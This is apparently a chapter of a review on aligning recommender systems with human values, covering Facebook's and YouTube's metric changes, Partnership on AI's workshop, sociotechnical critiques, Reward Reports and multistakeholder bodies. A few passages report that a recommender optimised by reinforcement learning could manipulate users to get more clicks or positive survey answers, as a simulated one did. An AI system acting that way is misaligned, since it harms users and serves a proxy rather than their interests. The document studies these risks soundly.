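Facebook made the most ambitious change that the agenda paper describes. Stray reconstructed the change in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. In late 2017, Facebook published a summary of research suggesting that people may feel worse after passively scrolling through posts but can benefit from interacting with people they care about. Mark Zuckerberg then told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and aim for "more meaningful social interactions".

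To measure meaningful interactions, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users what had been most meaningful to them, on the platform or off it. It then trained a model to predict meaningful interactions and added the predictions to the ranking. The underlying goal was well-being. Meaningful interaction was a proxy for well-being, and the model's prediction was a proxy for meaningful interaction. Users answered the survey but did not help choose either metric.

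Facebook estimated that a related change to its video product reduced time spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. This is good evidence that the company accepted less engagement, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that users were better off. Facebook published no evaluation of whether they were. It could have measured users' well-being before and after the change and compared the difference with that in a group of non-users, as a standard from the IEEE, an engineering association, recommends.

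YouTube disclosed less. Between 2012 and 2016 it was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, but around 2015 it also began to add metrics for user satisfaction and "social responsibility", though it has not said exactly what they measure. Its decision to penalize clickbait reduced engagement at first, but John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* reports that engagement recovered within months as people looked for more satisfying videos. If so, YouTube lost little by making the change, and the example is a poor guide to cases where users' interests and revenue conflict for longer.

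Stray called such efforts "narrow alignment". He thought this was much easier than aligning AGI because designers can watch how existing systems behave and correct them. He hoped the work would also help with AGI, but he considered it worth doing anyway. This reverses the emphasis of the 2019 post and makes the project easier to defend to people who don't expect AGI soon.

### Four directions for research

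The agenda paper proposed four ways to do better than values engineering. The first was to develop useful measures of whether a recommender is aligned. Governments already tracked well-being by combining public statistics with people's reports of how they feel and what they do, and the IEEE had collected the measures most relevant to AI. The paper predicted much faster progress if researchers also had standard tests for each kind of recommender.

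The second direction was to involve the people a system affects, including non-users such as residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with traffic. The paper's example is a service that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and recipients. Researchers asked donors, drivers, recipients and staff about their priorities and built a model of each person's preferences. For each decision, the system combined the models' rankings using the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher it is ranked.

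Suppose four such models rank three food banks, with two points for first place and one for second. Two models rank the banks A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. B wins with five points because no model ranks it last, while A gets four despite having the most first places, and C gets three. The researchers reported that their system distributed food better and that participants thought it fairer. However, it served one local operation where it was fairly clear who the stakeholders were.

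Interactive value learning was the third direction and the closest to alignment research. An endless feed learns from people who make few deliberate choices, while search engine users state directly what they want. The paper proposed that recommenders keep learning users' values through interaction rather than from a fixed set of labels. For example, if engineers had weighted their metrics differently for news and music, a system could use inverse reward design to look for a combination consistent with both choices. Other methods would let the system choose the questions it would learn the most from.

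The last direction was to give more weight to people's considered judgments than to their immediate reactions. Many people, for example, say they watch more television than they later approve of. The paper suggested showing users a summary of their past month on a platform, giving them time to think, and asking how well it matched their goals. This resembles the monthly summary in Vendrov and Nixon's post.

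Of the four approaches that the paper presents as drawing on alignment work, only interactive value learning depends on alignment methods. The well-being measures come from public policy, the food-donation system comes from participatory design, and the argument for considered judgment also draws on political philosophy and bioethics. The paper includes no tests of the four approaches on a recommender.

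### The September 2020 workshop

Partnership on AI took these ideas to people who ran recommenders. In September 2020 it brought together 40 researchers, product managers, policy experts, journalists and civil society representatives. They discussed how recommenders choose content, what they should aim for instead of engagement, and which new technical methods could help. Five recommendations came out of the discussion:

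1. **Build better controls.** Users could adjust the mix of topics, for example, and see which items would appear or disappear as they did so.
2. **Develop standard survey questions.** Platforms could then compare how well different systems serve the same value.
3. **Pay users for better data.** A paid panel could answer a question every day, which few people will do for free.
4. **Recommend feeds, not items.** Ten articles on one politician might each be worth reading and still make a bad top ten.
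5. **Encourage other people to create feeds.** A user might trust a general feed from the BBC or a health feed from a doctor.

Participants who ran recommenders told the workshop that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted a control, which was a difficulty for the first recommendation. The figure is not a published measurement, but it fits the Netflix engineer's comment that customization often fails because nobody uses it. Poor design may be partly to blame, since a button such as "See less often" gives users little idea of what it will do. But even if ten times as many people used controls, 80–90% would still get the default. That is a problem for any design that relies on users to state their goals, including two of the three in the 2019 post.

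Paid surveys avoid this problem but create another. Partnership on AI suggested that with enough survey answers, a recommender could use reinforcement learning to find out what makes a user respond more positively. Such a recommender could also get more positive answers by changing the user, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did to get more clicks.

Journalists at the workshop's partner projects also had trouble with the measurements. A panel looking at local news found that four outlets supplied 85 of 100 top-five articles in a Des Moines feed. The panel called for more variety but didn't say how many outlets would be enough, so an engineer would have had no target.

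The workshop also produced what Partnership on AI called the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment. Its section on alignment algorithms includes inverse reward design and the Twitter study by Milli, Belli and Hardt. A separate section on fairness includes a Spotify study of the trade-off between relevance and fairness to artists, and a Google study that tests for unfairness by comparing how a recommender ranks pairs of items from different groups. The bibliography does not explain how the two sections relate.

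### A common list of values

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* was the first of these papers to be co-written by fairness researchers, alignment researchers and platform employees. Stray, who had moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, led the work. The 2022 preprint has 21 authors. The journal version has 22 and appeared in an issue dated June 2024, though Google's research site lists it under 2023.

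The authors saw values as the common ground between alignment and fairness, and defined them as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The definition comes from value-sensitive design, an approach that from the start considers everyone a technology affects. Under this definition, fairness is one of the values on the paper's list, and alignment is the general problem of getting a recommender to act on any of them.

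Some people asked why the authors wrote about values rather than harms, since harms might seem more urgent. The authors answered that a recommender has to choose something to show. A rule against false news doesn't determine which true news it should show.

To make the list, the researchers combined four existing collections, including a survey of AI ethics policies and a large BBC study of its users. They then discussed it with about 40 people from Partnership on AI's member organizations. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all participants were based in the United States. The researchers had expected this and added ideas from feminist ethics, African philosophy and a set of global virtues, though these sources only partly make up for the lack of participants from other countries. The journal version has 32 values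 under six themes.

| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness; control; agency |
| Well-being | Well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community; recognition; self-expression; care; personal growth; inspiration; entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness; accessibility; transparency; accountability |
| Public discourse | Accuracy; diversity; knowledge; civic engagement; tolerance |
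| Safety | Safety |
| Societal values | Progress; labor; tradition; environmental sustainability; duty |

An appendix suggests a way to measure each value and a design that might promote it. To measure control, for example, a platform could ask users whether they feel in control of their news feed. But these values often conflict. If someone who appears to have an eating disorder asks for diet videos, a recommender that respects their control may harm their health. To protect them, the recommender would have to infer a medical condition, which conflicts with privacy.

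The preprint is more careful than the 2019 post about the harm that recommenders cause, and it calls the evidence that they increase political polarization mixed. The journal version expresses more concern about engagement. It still finds little evidence that filter bubbles drive polarization, but it cites several lines of evidence that ranking by engagement makes polarization worse by favoring divisive content.

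### From a value to a product change

The paper also expands values engineering into a seven-step process, based partly on the authors' experience at several platforms. Its example is a news service that has decided to show more political diversity. The team first researches unintended consequences, because some people react against opposing views. To create a metric, it then pays raters to judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains a model to predict their judgments.

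Next, the team compares designs, such as links to other viewpoints below each article or a change to the ranking. If it chooses the ranking, it has to build a system that scores whole lists, because one article can't be diverse by itself. It tests the change on a small group of users. If diversity rises but engagement falls, the team has to persuade colleagues that the change is worth the loss in engagement. After launch, it sets guardrails, which limit how much any later change may reduce diversity. It also keeps checking whether the metric still works and whether readers are becoming more tolerant.

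Most of what is new here, compared with the three steps in the agenda paper, concerns the organization around the model. An engineer can build a good diversity metric and still fail to persuade the team responsible for engagement to accept it. Even if that team agrees, another team may undo the change six months later. Alignment research on inferring objectives does little to solve either problem.

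### What each field contributed

Platform employees contributed knowledge, little of it public, of how recommenders work and how companies change them. Alignment researchers contributed the concern with objectives. Stray and colleagues describe predicting users' survey answers as an emerging method for aligning recommenders with human values, but warn that the predictions are also proxies, which platforms must keep checking against real answers. They also hope that reinforcement learning could serve people's interests over months, but recognize that it might learn to manipulate people.

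Fairness research made the paper more precise about who gains and who loses. It separates fairness to the people who receive recommendations from fairness to those who supply the items. Improving recommendations for one group of users need not worsen them for another, so equalizing quality by lowering it for well-served users may be a bad trade. Suppliers, however, compete for limited attention, and small differences in score can have large effects.

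Suppose two articles have relevance scores of 0.50 and 0.48, and the first position gets 70% of readers' attention and the second 30%. A recommender that always puts the higher-scoring article first gives it more than twice the attention, though its score is only 4% higher. One family of fairness methods makes attention proportional to relevance over many feeds. Under these methods, the more relevant article would come first about 53% of the time and get about 51% of the attention.

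Fairness researchers had also shown that a metric can mean different things for different groups. If older people read more slowly, a platform that measures satisfaction by dwell time will overestimate theirs. This error raises both a fairness concern and the alignment concern about proxies. A platform could test for it by comparing dwell time with survey answers in each age group.

To deal with conflicts between people, the authors turned to social choice theory, the part of economics that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It can represent users, creators and bystanders together. But the authors point out that preferences are hard to discover, especially when people are uninformed or addicted, and that creators have reason to misreport theirs. Even with a voting rule, designers still face moral choices about whose preferences count and which rights a majority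 can't override.

The paper clearly combines people and concerns from all three fields, but whether it contains a joint finding or method is less clear. Its list of values is new, but its process is an idealized version of what companies already did, and the paper tests neither.

### What the authors left open

The paper lists eight open problems. The most basic is that there is no widely accepted process for deciding which values a recommender should put first, or who should settle the trade-offs. The journal version says it does not provide one, so a company could follow all seven steps correctly to promote a value its users never chose.

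Several of the other problems had already come up at the workshop. Platforms still needed better measures, controls that people want to use, and feedback that doesn't come from behavior. Companies already trained models on survey answers, but the authors found essentially no public research on the technique, so outsiders couldn't judge how well it worked. Most recommenders still optimized for immediate responses, and it was unclear how they could optimize for well-being over months or years.

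The remaining problems concerned knowledge and law. Researchers often couldn't tell whether social media makes people depressed or depressed people use it more. Experiments on the platforms could help, but outside researchers had trouble arranging them because of privacy, cost and companies' commercial interests. Lawmakers were also using terms that engineers couldn't apply, such as "amplification". If it means how common a type of content is in feeds compared with the platform as a whole, a spammer who floods the platform with that content can reduce its measured amplification while more people see it.

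Some alignment researchers remained interested in the agenda. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI and institutions together, cites it. The agenda's effect on platforms is harder to establish. The 2022 paper reports that methods for balancing the interests of users and suppliers were not yet in practical use, even though employees of Meta, Google and Spotify were among its authors. The discussion written up by Cunningham and colleagues showed that surveys did become common in ranking. But Facebook and YouTube had adopted survey-based metrics before Vendrov and Nixon published their post, so the spread of surveys is weak evidence that the agenda changed what platforms do.

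## What do sociotechnical accounts of alignment ask researchers to change?

Stray and colleagues left open who should decide which values a recommender puts first. Researchers who take a sociotechnical view of alignment begin with that question. They argue that a better objective can't by itself fix a system if an institution chooses the system's purpose, controls its data and decides whether anyone checks the results. They want alignment researchers to study the institution's decisions as well as the objective, and to give people affected by the system some power over those decisions.

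### What an objective leaves out

Engineers make a problem manageable by drawing a boundary around it and ignoring what lies outside. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues warned about the dangers of this kind of abstraction in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the warning to AI safety. They discuss several ways for abstraction to go wrong, and each could affect a feed:

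- Designers may model only part of the system. A ranking team might model readers and posts but not the publishers who rewrite headlines to suit the ranking.
- They may assume that a design suits every setting. A survey question that measures satisfaction well in one country might measure politeness in another.
- They may treat a disputed idea, such as fairness, as if a formula could settle it.
- They may overlook how the system changes its surroundings, as Facebook's ranking reportedly changed what European political parties published.
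- They may never consider leaving the system unbuilt. Dobbe and colleagues want this to remain an option when people still object.

An engineer could optimize a feed's objective perfectly and still make all five mistakes.

### Accidents that happened despite a safety feature

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the vocabulary of AI safety with real failures. They had written the paper by 2020, when both worked at the AI Now Institute at New York University. They started from a widely cited 2016 list of safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who defined an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected.

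In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Safety researchers had already studied how a system behaves when its supervisor is absent. Uber's managers had a way to review what operators were doing but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

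A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 was similar. The car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, but the driver could have taken over at any time. Alignment researchers call this safe interruptibility and have worked on how to guarantee it. Being able to take over did not prevent the crash, because the driver relied on the system too much and did not understand its limits.

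In Raji and Dobbe's third case, Netflix's public contest to improve its recommender exposed subscribers' viewing records, and subscribers sued. American law protects video records unusually strongly, and Netflix canceled another planned contest. In the terms of the 2016 list, the loss of privacy was a negative side effect. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have canceled the contest without the legal threat, since companies had done little about problems such as screen addiction, where the law was weaker. Engineers could have added privacy to the objective, but Netflix had little reason to ask them to.

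Institutions also decide what data a system can learn from. M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool that recommended cancer treatments. Health privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. The program ended before any doctor was confident enough to use the tool on patients.

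Raji and Dobbe chose these cases to match problems on the 2016 list, so the cases don't show how often institutions are to blame. Better software would also have helped, since neither car recognized what was in front of it. But the crashes support the narrower claim that a safety feature protects people only if someone has a reason to use it and knows when to.

### Uncertainty about values and disagreement over them

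Some alignment researchers would reply that a system can allow for its designers' mistakes. In Russell's approach, a machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer and learns from their behavior. Dobbe and colleagues think this works only when there is already a standard to learn. They distinguish uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system hasn't learned it, from what they call normative indeterminacy, where the people involved haven't agreed on one. More data reduces uncertainty. It may also show people what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

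Dobbe and colleagues sort existing research by how it deals with this problem. Alignment researchers tend to assume that a right answer exists and try to find it by learning preferences. Critics who believe that no scheme can rank everyone's values often recommend refusing a system altogether. Fairness researchers look for definitions that a community can accept, and measure whether outcomes are equitable. Dobbe and colleagues want designers to use all three approaches, because a system that learns preferences may suppress values it has no way to represent, and refusal alone doesn't produce a better system.

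*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* takes the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options are on a par, which means they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. The designers of a local news feed might face such a choice between showing more investigative reporting and showing more notices about neighborhood events. The first version of the paper (2019) also draws on Chang's idea that a person can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it.

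Chang was describing one person's choice. In a feed, the person who commits may not be the one who suffers the consequences, and Dobbe and colleagues accept that this makes the choice political. They propose giving people ways to dissent throughout a system's life. They also say that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety, not just a way to achieve it. This claim is harder to accept, because people can deliberate well and still approve a dangerous system. A safety researcher would also want to know whether the result is safe.

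### Two repairs of one feed

In a hypothetical city, 90% of a news feed's readers use it in English and 10% in Spanish. The feed ranks by clicks, and readers in both groups consider 40% of what they see worth their time. The company decides to fix the objective by adding predicted survey answers to the ranking score, as several platforms have done.

But the company runs the survey only in English, so the model never learns Spanish readers' tastes. The share of worthwhile items rises to 50% for English readers and falls to 25% for Spanish readers. The company measures only the rise, from 40% to 50%. Even if it surveyed readers in both languages, it would find an average of 47.5% (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 25), which still looks like an improvement.

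An engineer could fix this quickly by collecting Spanish answers and tracking each group separately, but nobody has a reason to look for the problem. The table compares the company's repair with one that follows the advice of Dobbe and colleagues.

| | Repair to the objective only | Repair that also covers the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The ranking team | The team, after consulting readers in both languages and local publishers |
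| What data does it use? | Survey answers in English | Answers in both languages, with a note of what the survey can't measure |
| Who can contest it? | Employees | Readers and publishers, who can demand a review |
| How does the company monitor effects? | Average survey score | Scores by language, plus changes in what publishers produce |
| What leads to a change? | A fall in the average | A fall for either group, or a successful complaint |

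Dobbe and colleagues describe the power to contest a system using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, exit and voice. Users have exit if they can leave without losing much, and voice if they can propose changes that the company seriously considers. People have come to depend on large platforms, which makes exit harder and voice more important.

The wider repair is slower and more expensive, and the groups may not agree. Dobbe and colleagues recommend settling in advance only the disagreements that would stop the system from working, and leaving the rest for the people affected to work out later. They don't say whose wishes should prevail if readers and publishers still disagree. They give designers good questions but don't test whether answering them leads to better systems.

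### Writing down what a system optimizes

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turns these questions into a document that designers fill in before releasing a system and revise afterwards. Fairness researchers had already developed standard documents for datasets and models, but Gilbert and colleagues thought these were too static for a system that keeps learning, because its effects can change after every update.

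Some sociotechnical accounts treat any system that its owners repeatedly retrain as a reinforcement learning system, and separate three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the system's immediate response to what it observes, such as a feed showing more sports after a reader opens a sports story. Behavior feedback changes the rule that produces those responses, for instance when engineers retrain the feed on last month's clicks. Exogenous feedback changes the world outside the system. Publishers may start writing for the algorithm, or navigation apps may send so many drivers through a town that its streets clog, as happened in Los Gatos, California. Designers can rarely predict exogenous feedback well enough to include it in an objective, so they need to keep looking for it.

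A Reward Report has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, when this version applies and whom to contact.
2. Optimization intent: what it optimizes and why, which other figures its owners monitor, and how similar systems have failed.
3. Institutional interface: whom it affects, whose interests its designers have left out, and how people can contest its decisions.
4. Implementation: how the reward, data and algorithm work.
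5. Evaluation: how the designers tested it, and how far those tests apply to real use.
6. Maintenance: when they will review the report, what would trigger an earlier review, and a log of every change.

Gilbert and colleagues used a published history to write a report for MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. It records the ranking formula:

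score = 0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(ratings received in the past 10 days)

Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Suppose film A has a rank of 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.20 for recent ratings, and film B has 0.90 and 0.80. A scores 0.875 and B scores 0.890, so B comes first. Before version 4.0, the site ranked by predicted rating alone and would have put A first. According to the report, the site made the change because of evidence that including popularity made users more satisfied.

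The report also lists what users can do if they dislike the results: rate more films, switch between three recommendation models, or ask the designers for changes on a public forum. The report leaves out film producers because the site is too small to affect them much. But every figure it lists for oversight measures size or use, such as monthly active users, and it reports no known cases of misalignment. A team could fill in the form honestly and still miss a group that the system serves badly, like the Spanish readers in the invented feed.

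Another example, best read as an illustration rather than a real deployment, shows how the log could help people contest a goal. A system recommends lanes and speeds to cars near a freeway exit. Officials notice that it holds back diesel vehicles, so they start monitoring diesel traffic but don't change the reward. Ten weeks later, residents of a nearby city complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials check the log, trace the problem to the system, and set up a task force to talk to the drivers. Without the earlier log entry, they might have treated the complaints as an ordinary traffic problem.

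Gilbert and colleagues worked on a report with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. The report includes questions about which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. But a company that writes its own report can answer vaguely, and the report itself doesn't give anyone a veto. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) therefore presents such reports as a step toward certification, in which regulators would use them to decide whether a company may run a system in a particular field.

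Reward Reports can fairly be called a joint result of the two fields, because they combine the documentation that fairness researchers developed with alignment researchers' concern about badly chosen rewards. Gilbert had also worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends the same approach for systems that don't formally use reinforcement learning. The examples show that people can write such reports, but not that the reports improve decisions. A platform could test whether they do by requiring reports for some ranking changes and not others, then comparing how quickly teams found and corrected harm in each case.

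### Testing a system in use

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and 11 colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a way to organize safety measurements. They borrowed from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as the result of interactions between people and machines. Engineers in some older industries could test each component separately and add up the results, but this doesn't work for software that people can use in many different ways.

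Sociotechnical accounts divide evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the model and its data, for example by counting factual errors. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes. Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on institutions, the economy or the environment, including some that appear only when very many people use the system.

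Suppose the invented news feed adds AI-written summaries, and 2% of them contain a serious error. Readers open 100,000 summaries a day, so they see 2,000 with serious errors. If a clear warning label means readers believe the errors only 30% of the time, the summaries mislead them 600 times a day. If a faint label raises this to 80%, the total is 1,600. A capability test would give both versions the same score. Researchers would have to study readers to find the difference, and study the city over a much longer time to find out whether its residents have stopped trusting local news.

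The last kind of study is the hardest, because the company can't easily compare the city with an identical one that has no feed. The layers also affect each other. Weidinger and colleagues note that filters for toxic language can remove a disproportionate amount of content from some groups, so a change that improves one safety score may worsen people's experience. Every evaluation also needs a standard for what counts as safe enough, and Dobbe and colleagues wanted to open this kind of choice to debate.

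### Safety and fairness researchers at Stanford

Researchers from both communities discussed these ideas at a workshop on November 16 and 17, 2023, a year when some of their colleagues were quarreling in public. Two Stanford centers and a laboratory at the Australian National University (ANU) hosted the workshop. Seth Lazar of ANU, who helped organize it, had written "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" (2023) with Alondra Nelson. He opened the workshop by arguing that people can set sensible goals for AI, such as safety, only if they combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

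*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) groups the talks under three topics: who takes part in AI safety, what its central terms mean, and what researchers should do next. The participants agreed most clearly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. They widely agreed that RLHF has limits, and many thought it came too late in a model's development. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the Reward Reports paper, pointed out that RLHF assumes people's preferences are stable and don't depend on context. It also assumes that developers can sensibly add up different users' preferences. Outsiders can rarely check this because companies keep most of their reward models private.

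They disagreed more about what should replace a single set of values. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested training AI to follow the norms of the community it works in, partly by learning from stories. Audience members asked who would decide a community's norms and what would happen to its minorities. Riedl said the norms should come from the group that uses the system, but acknowledged that there was no technical solution yet for minority interests.

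Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, proposed a method from safety engineering. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, then map who controls what and look for actions that could lead to those losses. Participants doubted that this would work well for intentional harm or for chatbots, which can receive and produce almost anything. The method also assumes that the analysts already know which losses matter, so it can miss harms they didn't list, just as an incomplete objective can.

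Other participants worried that companies evaluate their own models with profit in mind, and that researchers reduce complicated social ideas to simplistic formulas too early. Several speakers and audience members noted that AI safety work rarely included community advocacy groups, which might know about harms that developers and academics had missed.

### How alignment researchers responded

The most direct reply came at the workshop, where Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the alignment theorem he had proved with Zhuang about objectives that leave something out. He replaced the one person who cares about many attributes with many people who each care about a different one. The proof stays the same, but leaving out an attribute now means leaving out a person. Suppose that, in the earlier feed example, one group cares only about diversity and another only about well-being. Both groups end up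 worse off than before, because diversity and well-being fall to zero.

This partly answers the criticism that the theorem leaves out conflict between people. It gives a designer who cares only about safety a reason to consult more widely. But it doesn't provide a way to weigh people's interests once everyone is included. The audience also questioned how well it fits real systems, where the things people care about may be correlated.

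*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, discusses how to choose values for AI when people disagree. At the workshop, Gabriel and Nahema Marchal presented STELA, a method for letting groups of people write rules for a language model. Researchers choose sample outputs, ask focus groups to discuss them, turn the discussions into rules, and have experts review the result. The study's participants were women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos in the United States. Their rules differed in important ways from those written by developers, and participants said they found the process empowering.

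Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used voting instead. They asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules and suggest new ones, kept those with enough support, and trained a model on them. The model performed as well as one trained on the company's own rules and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. But participants at the workshop worried that requiring broad agreement favors the majority. They also questioned whether private companies should run democratic processes.

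Both projects changed who writes the objective, which answers part of the sociotechnical criticism. They did much less about what happens after it is written. Citizens can challenge a political constitution in court or break its rules in protest, and the participants saw a need for similar ways to respond to a model during and after training. A company that asks the public for rules can still decide alone what to build and whether to keep the rules.

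### Later work

Other researchers have since taken up parts of these accounts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among people who label data for language models, draws on Weidinger and colleagues' three layers. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at how papers in AI safety and AI ethics deal with each other's concerns. Only a small minority engage closely with the other field, and the two fields meet most directly on value alignment. Some papers apply safety methods, such as models that predict human approval, to ethical questions, such as whose values a system should follow. Others reject this approach because they doubt that anyone can combine disputed values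 into a single target. Dobbe and colleagues made much the same objection in 2021.

Ethics and safety research seem closer on evaluation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure and point out that testing a model's behavior doesn't show its effect on people. They also cite safety researchers who found that tools for detecting whether a model believes a statement might instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for joint work is a shared account of what evaluations can prove. Their ranking of opportunities is tentative, because a language model identified the themes and they did not check its coding against independent human judgments.

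They left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their comparison because it remains unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from other AI safety research. Some of the safety papers they examined discuss ethical concerns alongside technical ones without combining them, which they suggest may be partly due to recent calls for a sociotechnical approach.

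## What did multistakeholder bodies contribute?

Researchers can write agendas and documentation templates by themselves, but they usually need a company's agreement to run an experiment on its users, study its logs or change how it ranks posts. A multistakeholder body, where companies, researchers, civil society groups and sometimes governments deliberate, might be able to get that agreement. Four such bodies have tried to connect the fields or open recommenders to outside scrutiny: the Partnership on AI, a project of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The Christchurch initiative gave outside researchers access to data at two platforms. No platform is clearly known to have changed its recommender because of any of the four.

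### The Partnership on AI

Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other large companies formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organizations (VentureBeat, 2020), and over half were non-profits, civic groups or human rights groups. The Partnership tries to build agreement on good practice among its members, but it can't force a company to adopt anything.

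Partnership on AI brought the three fields together. The speakers at its September 2020 workshop on recommenders included Rachel Thomas, who directed a university center for applied data ethics, and it illustrated its account of the workshop with a diagram by Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher. Platform employees shared their experience, such as how few users adjust controls, but not data that outsiders could analyze.

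Access Now, an international digital rights organization, had joined about a year earlier. In announcing that it was joining, it wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and that governments also needed to enforce existing safeguards and create new, binding ones. It resigned on October 13, 2020, weeks after the workshop.

In its resignation letter, Access Now gave two main reasons for leaving. It had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership, and had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought members disagreed too much to produce anything Access Now could use. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational resource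 on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that consensus among such different members takes time and that the organization had been running programs for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes. For example, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw, and the Partnership's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those issues internally. She declined to name the companies involved in the fairness work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

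Her reply doesn't do much to answer the first complaint. A company can enter a contest without changing any of its products, and nobody outside can check a change at an unnamed company. The second complaint is partly about the limits of any consensus body. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members, supported bans. The Partnership had taken a firm position against algorithms that assess defendants before trial, but it was unlikely to support a ban on a product that some of its best-known members sold. Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but they announced this during huge protests over racial justice, and Lyons did not claim credit for it.

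In November 2020, after Access Now left, the Partnership announced the AI Incident Database, a tool for recording harm from AI systems. Its main contributions to recommender alignment remain the workshop, the early research agenda and the consultation that helped Stray and colleagues compile their list of values.

### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI is a separate organization in which member countries support expert working groups on AI. Its Social Media Governance project began in 2020 and received support from CEIMIA, an AI center in Montréal. The experts publish in their own names and do not speak for governments, so they can propose a study but can't order a company to take part.

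*Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) sets out the project's method. Its authors worked in computer science, data science and disinformation research. The alignment researcher Stuart Russell was a member of the project, and Jonathan Stray advised it throughout. Several recommender engineers spoke to the authors off the record.

Knott and colleagues started from the problem that a recommender learns from behavior it has already influenced. Theoretical models show that this could lead users towards harmful content, but studies of real platforms had conflicting results on whether it happened. Knott and colleagues blamed the studies' methods. Nearly all the studies came from outside the companies and used public data, browser logs, or automated accounts that followed recommendations. If people who watch more recommended videos also watch more extremist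 ones, the recommender may have led them there, or they may have been looking for such videos anyway. An automated account can show what the recommender offers, but not how it changes a user's interests, because the account has none.

Companies already have a better method. To improve a recommender, they give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups behave. Knott and colleagues proposed that governments ask companies to measure harm in these experiments, alongside the usual measures of engagement. The company would report only the effects and keep its code and users' data private. Users would notice no difference, because the company would have run the experiments anyway.

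The report proposes two types of metric. Endpoint metrics concern the harmful content itself, and pathway metrics concern movement towards it. An invented example shows why a study might need both. A company gives two versions of its recommender to 100,000 users each. Over three months, 400 people in one group and 300 in the other open posts that come close to promoting extremism. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 26 people, so the recommender is the likely cause. But if only four people in the first group and three in the second open terrorist videos, the company can conclude almost nothing from that endpoint.

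A pathway metric is also a proxy. Some people open extremist posts to report them or argue with them, so the researchers also need to check that the metric measures what they think it does, and the report includes ways to do this. The method is also limited because a company that tests only the versions it was already considering may never compare its feed with one that depends much less on engagement.

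Knott and colleagues also wanted communities to define harmful content, with those who suffer most from it having the most influence. They tried this in New Zealand by consulting groups that are frequent targets of hate speech. But for the study itself, they suggested starting with terrorist and violent extremist content, because companies and governments already worked together on it. Companies were sharing a database of such material through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Starting there made the study more practical but put off the harder question of who should define harm when companies and the people affected disagree.

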